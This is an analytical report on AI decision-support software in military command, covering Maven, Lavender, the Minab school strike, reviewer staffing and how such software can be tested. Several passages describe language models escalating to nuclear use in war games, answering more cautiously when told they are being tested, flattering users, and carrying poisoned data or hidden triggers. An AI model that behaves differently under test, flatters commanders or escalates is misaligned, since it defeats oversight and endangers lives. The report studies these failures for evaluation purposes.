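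Anthropic challenged two designations in court, with split results so far. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither decides whether a language model should help choose targets.

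Anthropic's limits only partly fit the pattern of worrying about weapons and forgetting software, because one of them concerned mass surveillance, which largely relies on software at rest. The company objected to machines that kill without a human decision and to a government watching its own citizens, both of which the public has long feared. Neither limit covered helping an officer rank targets abroad, although this was probably the use with the most immediate effect on whether people lived or died.

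One reasonable defence of this choice is that an officer can reject a bad recommendation, but this depends on the officer having the time and information to do so. A supplier that does not know how its model was used in a strike cannot check whether the officer had them. A company might also think that a short list of limits is easier to defend than a long one.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe other companies that had earlier set similar limits and then relaxed them. Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to directly facilitate injury, until the company removed that commitment in February 2025. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing or using weapons, which left room for a planning tool. Meta's rules for its Llama models prohibited all military uses,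 yet in November 2024 the company made the models available to US defence agencies through partners. One of these partners, Scale AI, promoted its version for "planning military or intelligence operations". Command software was thus among the first things companies allowed when they relaxed their rules in 2024.

The dispute about killer robots and surveillance also drew public attention to the use of AI in a targeting system, which Anthropic had not tried to stop. *Military Times* tagged its story about the September hearing with "Anthropic" as well as "Maven", "Palantir" and "Minab school".

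### Advice on whether to go to war

Erskine and Miller argue that attention has widened but not far enough. They say scholars and policymakers are preoccupied with AI used to fight wars, namely autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. They think both deserve study, but that AI used in deciding whether to start a war is relatively neglected. They want attention to move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

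They expect AI to affect these decisions in two ways. Automated defences could start a conflict without anyone deciding to, for example if autonomous vehicles from two navies react to each other or if software responds to a cyber-attack. Decision-support systems could also give leaders predictions, such as how likely a neighbour is to invade, and leave the decision to them. Some early versions of these systems exist. Contractors working with American special forces built a tool to predict Taliban attacks, and intelligence agencies already use AI in the analysis that leaders read.

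A wrong prediction at this level could do more harm than any single targeting error and be harder to trace. If a program overestimates the chance of an attack, a president might strike first and never learn whether the attack would have come. Erskine and Miller add that leaders may trust a chatbot too much because its fluent answers resemble human judgement.

The claim of neglect is plausible but needs some qualification. Erskine and Miller are introducing a special issue with 13 other research articles on the subject, following an earlier collection in 2024, so scholars are no longer ignoring it. Biden and Xi have also discussed one version of the problem, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. And there has been less to report. Erskine and Miller themselves describe direct use of AI by leaders as "imminent and inevitable", whereas journalists writing about Gaza and Iran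 had strikes, victims and named systems to investigate. AI advice to leaders may get similar attention after the first known disaster, as target recommendation did.

### Planning and logistics

Software that plans campaigns or moves supplies gets some attention, but much less than software that names targets. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for governments to consider how AI embedded "across military planning and targeting" changes what commands see and how quickly they act. But the 2026 demands from rights groups concern targeting decisions and kill chains, and most of them don't cover programs that draft campaign plans or forecast fuel needs. Coverage of the Air Force's planning trials came mainly from its own public affairs staff and the defence trade press, which wrote mostly about speed and accuracy.

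Most logistics software probably deserves no more attention than it gets. A bad forecast of spare parts is a nuisance, and advocacy groups with small staffs have more important things to investigate. Software for planning military campaigns deserves more attention because, before anyone draws up a list of targets, a plan can determine which cities a force attacks and how long a war lasts.

So far, the backlash that the Defense Science Board feared has not spread to these uses. The Pentagon kept extending Maven into logistics even after Minab.

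## Does a human decision before the use of force justify lighter rules?

The main argument for treating Maven more leniently than an autonomous weapon is that a person decides before anyone fires. The argument has four premises:

1. A person decides whether to use force.
2. That person is able to judge the software's recommendation.
3. The person has enough time to judge it.
4. The person will therefore catch an error in the software, or else become responsible for acting on it.

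If all of this is true, a bad recommendation from Maven is much like bad advice from a junior analyst, which weapon reviews don't cover. Governments could then regulate the officer and the missile and leave the software to ordinary quality control.

### The case for relying on the officer

The claim that a person decides whether to use force is easy to defend. No command system that governments have disclosed clearly starts attacks by itself, and the law of war places its duties on the people who plan or order an attack.

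Officers may also have information that the software lacks, such as why a commander wants a certain bridge left standing. In at least one basic task, identifying objects, people were more accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The models have probably improved since then.

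Software could also give people more time for checking. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that in a perfect world AI would take over technical details and leave people more time for matters such as compliance with the law of war. Maven has already removed much of the copying between systems, and a force could spend the saved hours examining targets. Kahn also expects armed forces to assign responsibility after accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when a ship runs aground.

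Heavier rules might even lead to more deaths if they kept useful software from people who make mistakes without it. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the US air war in the Middle East since 2014. They describe flawed intelligence, rushed targeting and a strike that killed a child who had been mistaken for an object. Much of this happened before Maven existed in anything like its present form, so human judgement alone isn't a high standard to beat.

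Software that searched for schools near a target, or compared an old file with a new satellite image, might well prevent some of these deaths. But militaries rarely request such features and so don't get them, according to Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current practice can produce the same errors faster. The Air Force's best planning tool beat its human planners in 2025 at producing tactically valid plans, but that is little evidence that it would protect civilians.

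The humanitarian argument is a good reason to use command software but a weaker reason to exempt it from demanding tests, because testing is how a military would find out whether the software saves lives.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Experiments can show how well people judge a machine's advice. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who defended the cyberspace exclusion in Directive 3000.09, ran one with Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. The experimenters also varied how competent they made the adviser sound.

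People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described also mattered. A short course that teaches officers a little about AI might therefore make them more deferential to it. Practice with a particular tool may work better than general knowledge of AI.

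Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it as enemy or civilian, and decided whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 percent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

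The participants didn't know that the robot was guessing, and the experimenters had deliberately made the task hard, so deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it looks. The participants were also civilians, whereas military staff have training and a professional duty to get the answer right. Kahn argues that armed forces can shape how people use AI through testing, doctrine and rigorous training.

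The Air Force's planning trials used military subjects, but they were not designed to measure how readily people accept a bad plan. To measure this automation bias, the organisers would have to plant bad plans among the good ones and count how many the battle managers accepted. This would add little expense to a trial that already has the staff, software and scenarios.

Military crews have made fatal errors both by accepting a computer's mistake and by misreporting correct computer data. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the American crew fired, killing both airmen. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The cruiser's combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might. Advice to trust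 machines less might have prevented the Tornado shootdown, but it would not have prevented the *Vincennes* crew's error.

Kahn gives an example in which people are right to defer to a computer. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they do. The Navy can know the computer is more reliable because launches are similar and everyone sees at once whether one has failed. Target recommendations vary much more, and an analyst may never learn that a building recommended as a target was a school.

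An officer therefore needs to know when the software tends to be wrong, and realistic testing is the main way to find out. This makes the argument for lighter rules partly circular. Under that argument, the software can skip detailed testing because a person can judge its output, but the person needs the test results to judge it well.

### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known accounts of what can happen to human review under pressure come from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and its Lavender system marks people. The reporting on both relies largely on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

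Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. In November 2023, the army said that Gospel makes a recommendation to a human researcher, and that the goal is for it to match the researcher's own identification completely. A complete match would be reassuring if the researcher worked without seeing the recommendation first, but otherwise it could equally mean that the researcher had stopped disagreeing.

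Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by *+972 Magazine*, relied on accounts from six intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and, at its peak, had marked as many as 37,000. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90 percent accurate, and about two weeks into the war the army broadly approved using the lists. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

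At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes per name. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked, although this is not an estimate of how many the army attacked or killed.

Checking that the target was male was also a poor way to catch Lavender's errors. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Many of these people would also be men. Looking at the same screen for longer wouldn't have helped much unless the officer could find out who was holding the phone.

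The army disputed this account, telling *The Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the legal requirements. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that a system's precise role in a particular attack is difficult to establish without privileged access. The 20-second figure is best treated as credible testimony about some officers in the first weeks of the war, not as an average for the whole army.

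The army says analysts judged the recommendations, while the officers say some analysts barely looked at them. A person decides in both versions, so either would satisfy a rule that requires only a human decision.

The officers also said that commanders at first accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Because people set that limit, even a perfect check of Lavender's output would have left it in place, so some of the harm in Gaza isn't evidence about software.

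### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials cited in AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) said the missiles killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. Other counts differ, and Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

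The United States almost certainly carried out the strike, although it has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November.

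The fullest account of what went wrong comes from officials involved in that unreleased review, who spoke to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises their account, which begins years before the war:

- By 2017, builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.
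- In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting. That database continued to list the compound as military.
- Before the strike, staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes.
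- Some users expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions. It isn't clear why they believed this.
- Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

Officials have disagreed about how much AI contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it probably reflected a common human mistake. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg later listed over-reliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated imagery. These accounts can be reconciled, since people left a wrong record in the database and others then relied on Maven to flag it.

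Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that data quality is mainly the government's job. Palantir may well be right about the contract, but Maven's users had a different idea of what it did, and a realistic trial that included a few outdated records could have exposed the misunderstanding. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. This is some of the best evidence that command software can make strikes safer. It also suggests that the Pentagon could have had such a check before the war if it had asked.

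Claude's role is even less certain. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that it helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude handled the Minab file, and Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether it had any role in the strike.

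Accounts also differ on why the United States chose the site. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that American forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Officials cited by Bloomberg described an outdated listing of a Revolutionary Guard facility. Both accounts could be true. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target was more than negligence.

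A person probably made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed so, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But it matters what that person could see. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones. Yet the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so someone with a reason to look could have found it online.

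Minab also gives little support to the idea that the person who decides takes responsibility for the error. Gizmodo reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed that target to Central Command. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers. An investigator could blame the agency that kept the record, the managers who never connected the two databases, the staff who relied on Maven, or the commander who approved the strike, and each could blame someone else. This problem predates AI, since none of the deadly failures that The New York Times described from the Pentagon's archive led to a finding of wrongdoing.

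### How many people would it take to check?

Steven Feldstein, who testified at the September hearing in Congress, told O'Connor that people have very little time to review the intelligence behind targets. With enough reviewers, they could have more. Reviewing *N* targets for *t* minutes each takes *N* × *t* ÷ 60 person-hours. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 targets that American forces hit in the first 24 hours of the war, rounding up to whole reviewers.

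| Time per target | Person-hours | Reviewers working all 24 hours without pause | Reviewers working eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 167 | 500 |

Reviewing each target for ten minutes would have taken only 21 people working ordinary shifts, a team the Pentagon could easily have staffed. Spending an hour on each would have taken 125, far fewer than the 2,000 or more in the old targeting cell from the Iraq war. The real number would be somewhat higher, because reviewers also have to read the files of targets they reject, and getting a second opinion doubles the work.

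Forces can also review fixed targets before a war. Seven people working eight hours a day for 30 days could spend about 100 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. They would still need a quick final check for changes, but a review of that length could have found a playground that had been visible since 2018. The pace is harder to sustain once fighting begins. American forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, or about 430 a day, and reviewing each for an hour would have taken 54 people working eight hours a day.

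Central Command had one person left on its civilian-harm team, down from ten. In an eight-hour day, that person could have spent 29 seconds on each of the first day's targets, not much longer than the officer in Abraham's report spent. The original ten could have spent nearly five minutes on each. Other staff also review targets, so these figures don't cover all the checking, but they show how much staffing can affect the time available for review. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment.

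More reviewers are not enough if they all read the same file. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, that the file contains evidence of the mistake in half of these cases, and that a reviewer notices such evidence 80 percent of the time. The number of mistakes that get through is:

50 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 30

An equally good second reviewer who reads the same file, and whose lapses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would reduce this to 26. Giving the original reviewer fresh imagery and other sources, so that the evidence is there in 90 percent of cases, would reduce it to 14. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real limit. People can't find a mistake that leaves no trace in the file, however long they study it. The Minab file may have contained such a mistake, because the analyst's 2019 remarks were in another system.

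Some of the software's mistakes are omissions, which the reviewer never gets to approve or reject. Bruun and Bo point out that software trained on unrepresentative data may fail to detect some civilians near a target, such as people in wheelchairs. The officer then sees nobody marked near the target and can't tell from the display that someone was missed. Software can also leave out a better option. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, report that early decision-support systems in intelligence work have already narrowed the choices people perceive before any human review begins. Because a veto does little to correct omissions, the reviewer needs raw imagery or a colleague who has looked at the area without the software's markings.

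### When lighter rules make sense

A human decision justifies lighter rules when the person has evidence beyond what the software selected, knows where the software tends to fail, and has enough time and authority to refuse. Campaign planning can meet these conditions. If staff spend two weeks comparing a Thunderforge plan with one that officers wrote separately, they have a reasonable chance of finding its faults, and a commander can easily send it back. Most logistics forecasts are similar, because staff can compare them with what units actually use.

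High-volume target recommendation usually fails at least one condition. It could pass if commanders limited the number of targets to what their reviewers could handle and gave those reviewers separate sources. To qualify for lighter rules, a force would also have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes, by planting known errors before a war and examining the results of real strikes during it. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends more on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than on whether a person or a machine decided. Without such checks, a low rejection rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is really reviewing its recommendations.

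Making the officer responsible is still worthwhile, because an officer who expects to answer for a strike may check the file more carefully. But it is a poor substitute for testing the software, because the officer answers for one attack at a time, usually after it has happened, and cannot correct a fault that is sending similar files to every other officer.

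## What happens when command software is wrong, tampered with or misaligned?

Testers have a good idea of how to look for faults in a missile, but when command software drafts plans, they often cannot say what a correct result would be.

### Testing a missile and testing a plan

To test whether a missile can recognise a tank, engineers can fire it at an old tank on a range, record whether it hits, and repeat the test in rain, in smoke and near decoys. Failure is easy to recognise, since everybody agrees that a missile has failed if it hits a bus. But thousands of live shots would cost too much. For autonomous systems in general, the Defense Science Board recommended simulating thousands of cases, then running live tests at the edges of the system's operating range to confirm that the simulation matches reality.

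A plan for a day of air strikes is harder to evaluate. The commander carries out only one plan, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have gone, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Testers can simulate the battle, but they have to guess how the enemy would respond, and a wrong guess affects every simulated result.

Software that learns is harder to test. The board wrote that for such software "there is no single, known correct answer", because it may find a useful pattern that nobody expected and improve on its earlier answers. A tester who compared the new output with last year's approved answers would mark the improvement as a fault. The board considered the Pentagon's methods inadequate for learning software and wanted testing to continue for as long as a force uses the software. It also suggested that researchers start from how armed forces come to trust people, who also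 learn.

The board proposed logistics as the first testbed because results there are easy to measure. Several supply plans may fill the same order, but testers can check whether the goods arrived, how long they took and what they cost. Experienced logisticians can also judge a plan quickly once they know the stock and the request. The testbed would feed the software realistic scenarios, including human mistakes, and track its accuracy over time. If users found a new version's behaviour unacceptable, engineers would restore the previous one. The board hoped to apply the lessons to software that is harder to test.

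How well those lessons carry over depends on what the software produces.

| Software | What testers can measure | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's target recognition | Whether it hit the right object | Results in conditions nobody tried |
| Supply planner | Delivery times, costs and shortages | Results in a rare crisis |
| Target recommender | Whether a listed building is what the software says it is | Whether attacking it would help |
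| Air attack planner | Whether the aircraft have enough fuel, range and weapons | Whether another plan would have worked better |
| Forecast of unrest | Whether the unrest happened | Whether a different policy would have prevented it |

Testing software that recommends targets is closer to testing a missile than to testing software that plans attacks, because there is a correct answer to whether a building is a school. Testers could run the software on a few thousand buildings whose use they have already verified and count its errors. Attack plans are harder to test because they have no single correct answer, but that is a poor reason not to test software that recommends targets.

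### Prizes for persuasiveness

The board faced the hardest version of the problem in its project to forecast social movements and compare possible American responses. It proposed a two-round competition. In the qualifying round, the organisers would give each system data that ended just before a past event, such as the start of the fighting in Ukraine. A system would pass if the real outcome was among the likely outcomes it generated. This favours long lists, since a list of twenty outcomes is more likely to include the right one than a list of two.

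Past events are an even weaker test for language models, whose training data may describe those events. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests nine models on 136 tactical scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. Unless the war behind a scenario is well disguised, a model might reproduce what happened instead of working out what to do.

The second round would cover events that were still unfolding. Since the truth about them was not yet known, the board proposed two kinds of prize. One would reward the most persuasive predictions, judged by how clearly and briefly a system identified causes and by the evidence it gave for them. The other would reward the most complete lists of possible futures. Government officials who might use the system would help choose the winners.

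The board had a sensible reason for rewarding clear explanations, which can help users notice when a model does not suit their problem. But persuasiveness is a weak test of accuracy, because a false account can be clear, short and full of genuine evidence, and officials are likely to find an account convincing when it matches what they already think. Competitors will learn what the judges like, so over several rounds the competition could produce systems that are good at convincing officials, whether or not their forecasts come true.

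The organisers could have waited to see whether the system's forecasts came true. The board cited a research programme that gave seven days' warning of civil protests and three weeks' warning of disease outbreaks, so many forecasts could have been checked within a month. A standard way to mark them is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the system gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A system that gives a protest an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if the protest takes place and 0.64 if it doesn't. Such scores would not settle the value of the system's advice, because if a president takes one course of action, no later event can show what another would have achieved.

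### Language models in war games

Researchers have no real wars to test language models on, so they have used simulated ones. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues did this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, one model ran eight invented nations as they interacted over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios, with ten games for each combination, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

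All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant decline over the two weeks. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of its actions, none of GPT-4's, and about 7 percent of those taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers called the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledged that they had given some nations conflicting goals. All five models are now long out of date.

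Later work showed that a user could easily change such results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the setting that controls how random its answers are cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling it to write privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

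The remedies are easy to apply, and a headquarters should try them. But the de-escalation instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and if so few words can more than halve the score, careless wording could presumably raise it. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so the lower scores could reflect either good judgement or a general preference for mild options.

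The experiment that drew the most attention in 2026 was a set of simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

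In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, the kind aimed at an enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 percent of those with a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

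All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, but a rule of the simulation caused it in two of them. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme action short of total war, and the rule changed it to total war. Only Gemini chose total war deliberately. A critical post on the forum LessWrong based its mock headline, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, on this result. The criticism is fair for those three games, and accidents may have contributed to other escalation too, since they happened in 86 percent of games. But the rule does not explain why the models never made a concession.

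In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use with a different design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

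Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If a model had a separate 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use at every decision, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent

A small risk per answer can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in models and scenarios, and from how each side in Payne's games responded to the other's escalation.

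For a headquarters, the more worrying result may be how often the answers changed between runs of the benchmark. The answer was the same in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once cannot tell whether asking again would produce a different answer. Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so they cannot say whether human advisers would be more consistent.

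Their work still suggests how to test advice that has no correct answer. They recommend repeating every question, shuffling the order of the options, changing the country, testing each subject separately and checking whether the options leave out answers a model would otherwise give. These tests measure how stable the advice is and what changes it. Stable advice can still be bad. In the crisis scenarios, the benchmark's most consistent model also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

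Testers can also mark some answers as wrong without knowing which is best. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) counted how often three models chose civilian targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three did, which breaches the law of war. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. These are older models with no military adaptation, but the method would work on current ones. A buyer could set a limit on such choices without first agreeing on what a good campaign looks like.

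### When the test changes the answer

Even the language of a test can change the result. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Five of the models launched in nearly every run in either language. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A tester who asked directly might have recorded the refusal as a sign of safety.

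Models may also answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The questions varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 trials added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and it fell for every model.

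The sentence also changed the models' priorities. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This happened mainly because success and public support began to matter less, not because all the models became more concerned about civilians.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and the added sentence was unusually blunt. But an official acceptance test is likely to contain signs that it is a test, so a tester who gets a cautious answer has to ask whether a staff officer would get it too during a war. This problem is much smaller for a missile because its simple recognition software probably cannot tell a trial from a battle, although its makers may prepare it specially for the trial.

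### What the games leave out

Military organisations use war games mainly to study people. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how human leaders would behave in a crisis. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve at length but contains much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can easily check it against the training data.

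The models in Payne's games acted as national leaders, and their choices took effect immediately. A command program advises a staff that can ask for more information, consult allies and lawyers, or wait. Jensen and colleagues did not offer their models most of these options. When they repeated some questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19 percent of the crisis answers, usually to combine the other options or attach conditions.

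A military version of a model would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, so testers would need to examine the whole set-up. It might behave better than the public model, or it might behave worse because real files are out of date and real enemies jam sensors. These experiments also did not measure whether an officer would follow the model's advice. They are good evidence that the advice can be unstable and sensitive to wording, but they do not show how likely a headquarters is to start or widen a war because of it.

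### How command software can fail

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists technical failures that could affect command software and reports that researchers have observed them in experiments with advanced AI models. Apparently nobody has publicly confirmed one in a working command system, though a government would have good reasons to keep it secret. The table adds ordinary bad data, which has already contributed to a disaster.

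| Failure | What it could do in a headquarters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong data | List a school as a military building | Seen in war, at Minab |
| Poisoned training data | Teach a model to overlook one type of enemy vehicle | Experiments only |
| False inputs | Make decoys or faked signals look like an armoured unit | Experiments with AI; armies have long fooled people this way |
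| Hidden trigger | Name friendly forces as targets when a certain signal appears | Experiments only |
| Mis-specified goal | Favour minor targets that are easy to confirm | Experiments only |
| Goal that fails in new conditions | Recommend textbook moves against irregular fighters | Experiments only |
| Flattery of the user | Lower a casualty estimate that would hold up a mission | Experiments only |
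| Escalation | Recommend a strike that wins a battle but widens the war | Experiments only |

Tampering is difficult to find because an attacker can design it to pass the tests. If an enemy has poisoned a collection of images and testers draw their test images from the same collection, the testers may mark wrong answers as correct. A hidden trigger is even harder to find. If it appears in one input per million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1 percent chance of including it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that behaviour set off by a hidden trigger can survive standard safety measures, including attempts by testers to provoke it.

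A mis-specified goal can be just as hard to notice, even though nobody has attacked the software. Suppose developers reward a program whenever analysts confirm one of its targets. The program can get more reward by listing parked trucks than by looking for a hidden command post. Every target might be genuine, so the program would do well on an accuracy test while the campaign went badly.

Flattery is a special problem for any test that relies on users' opinions. A commander who wants to attack may rate a program highly because it gives a low casualty estimate. The board's prize for persuasiveness had the same weakness. Testers can check for flattery by giving the program the same evidence twice and changing only the opinion the user expresses. The casualty estimate should stay the same.

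### One fault in a thousand recommendations

Two programs can make the same number of mistakes on average and still carry very different risks. As a hypothetical example, suppose each produces 1,000 recommendations in a campaign. In the first program, each recommendation has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. In the second, there is a 2 percent chance that a single fault makes all 1,000 wrong, and otherwise every recommendation is right.

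| | Separate errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 20 | 20 |
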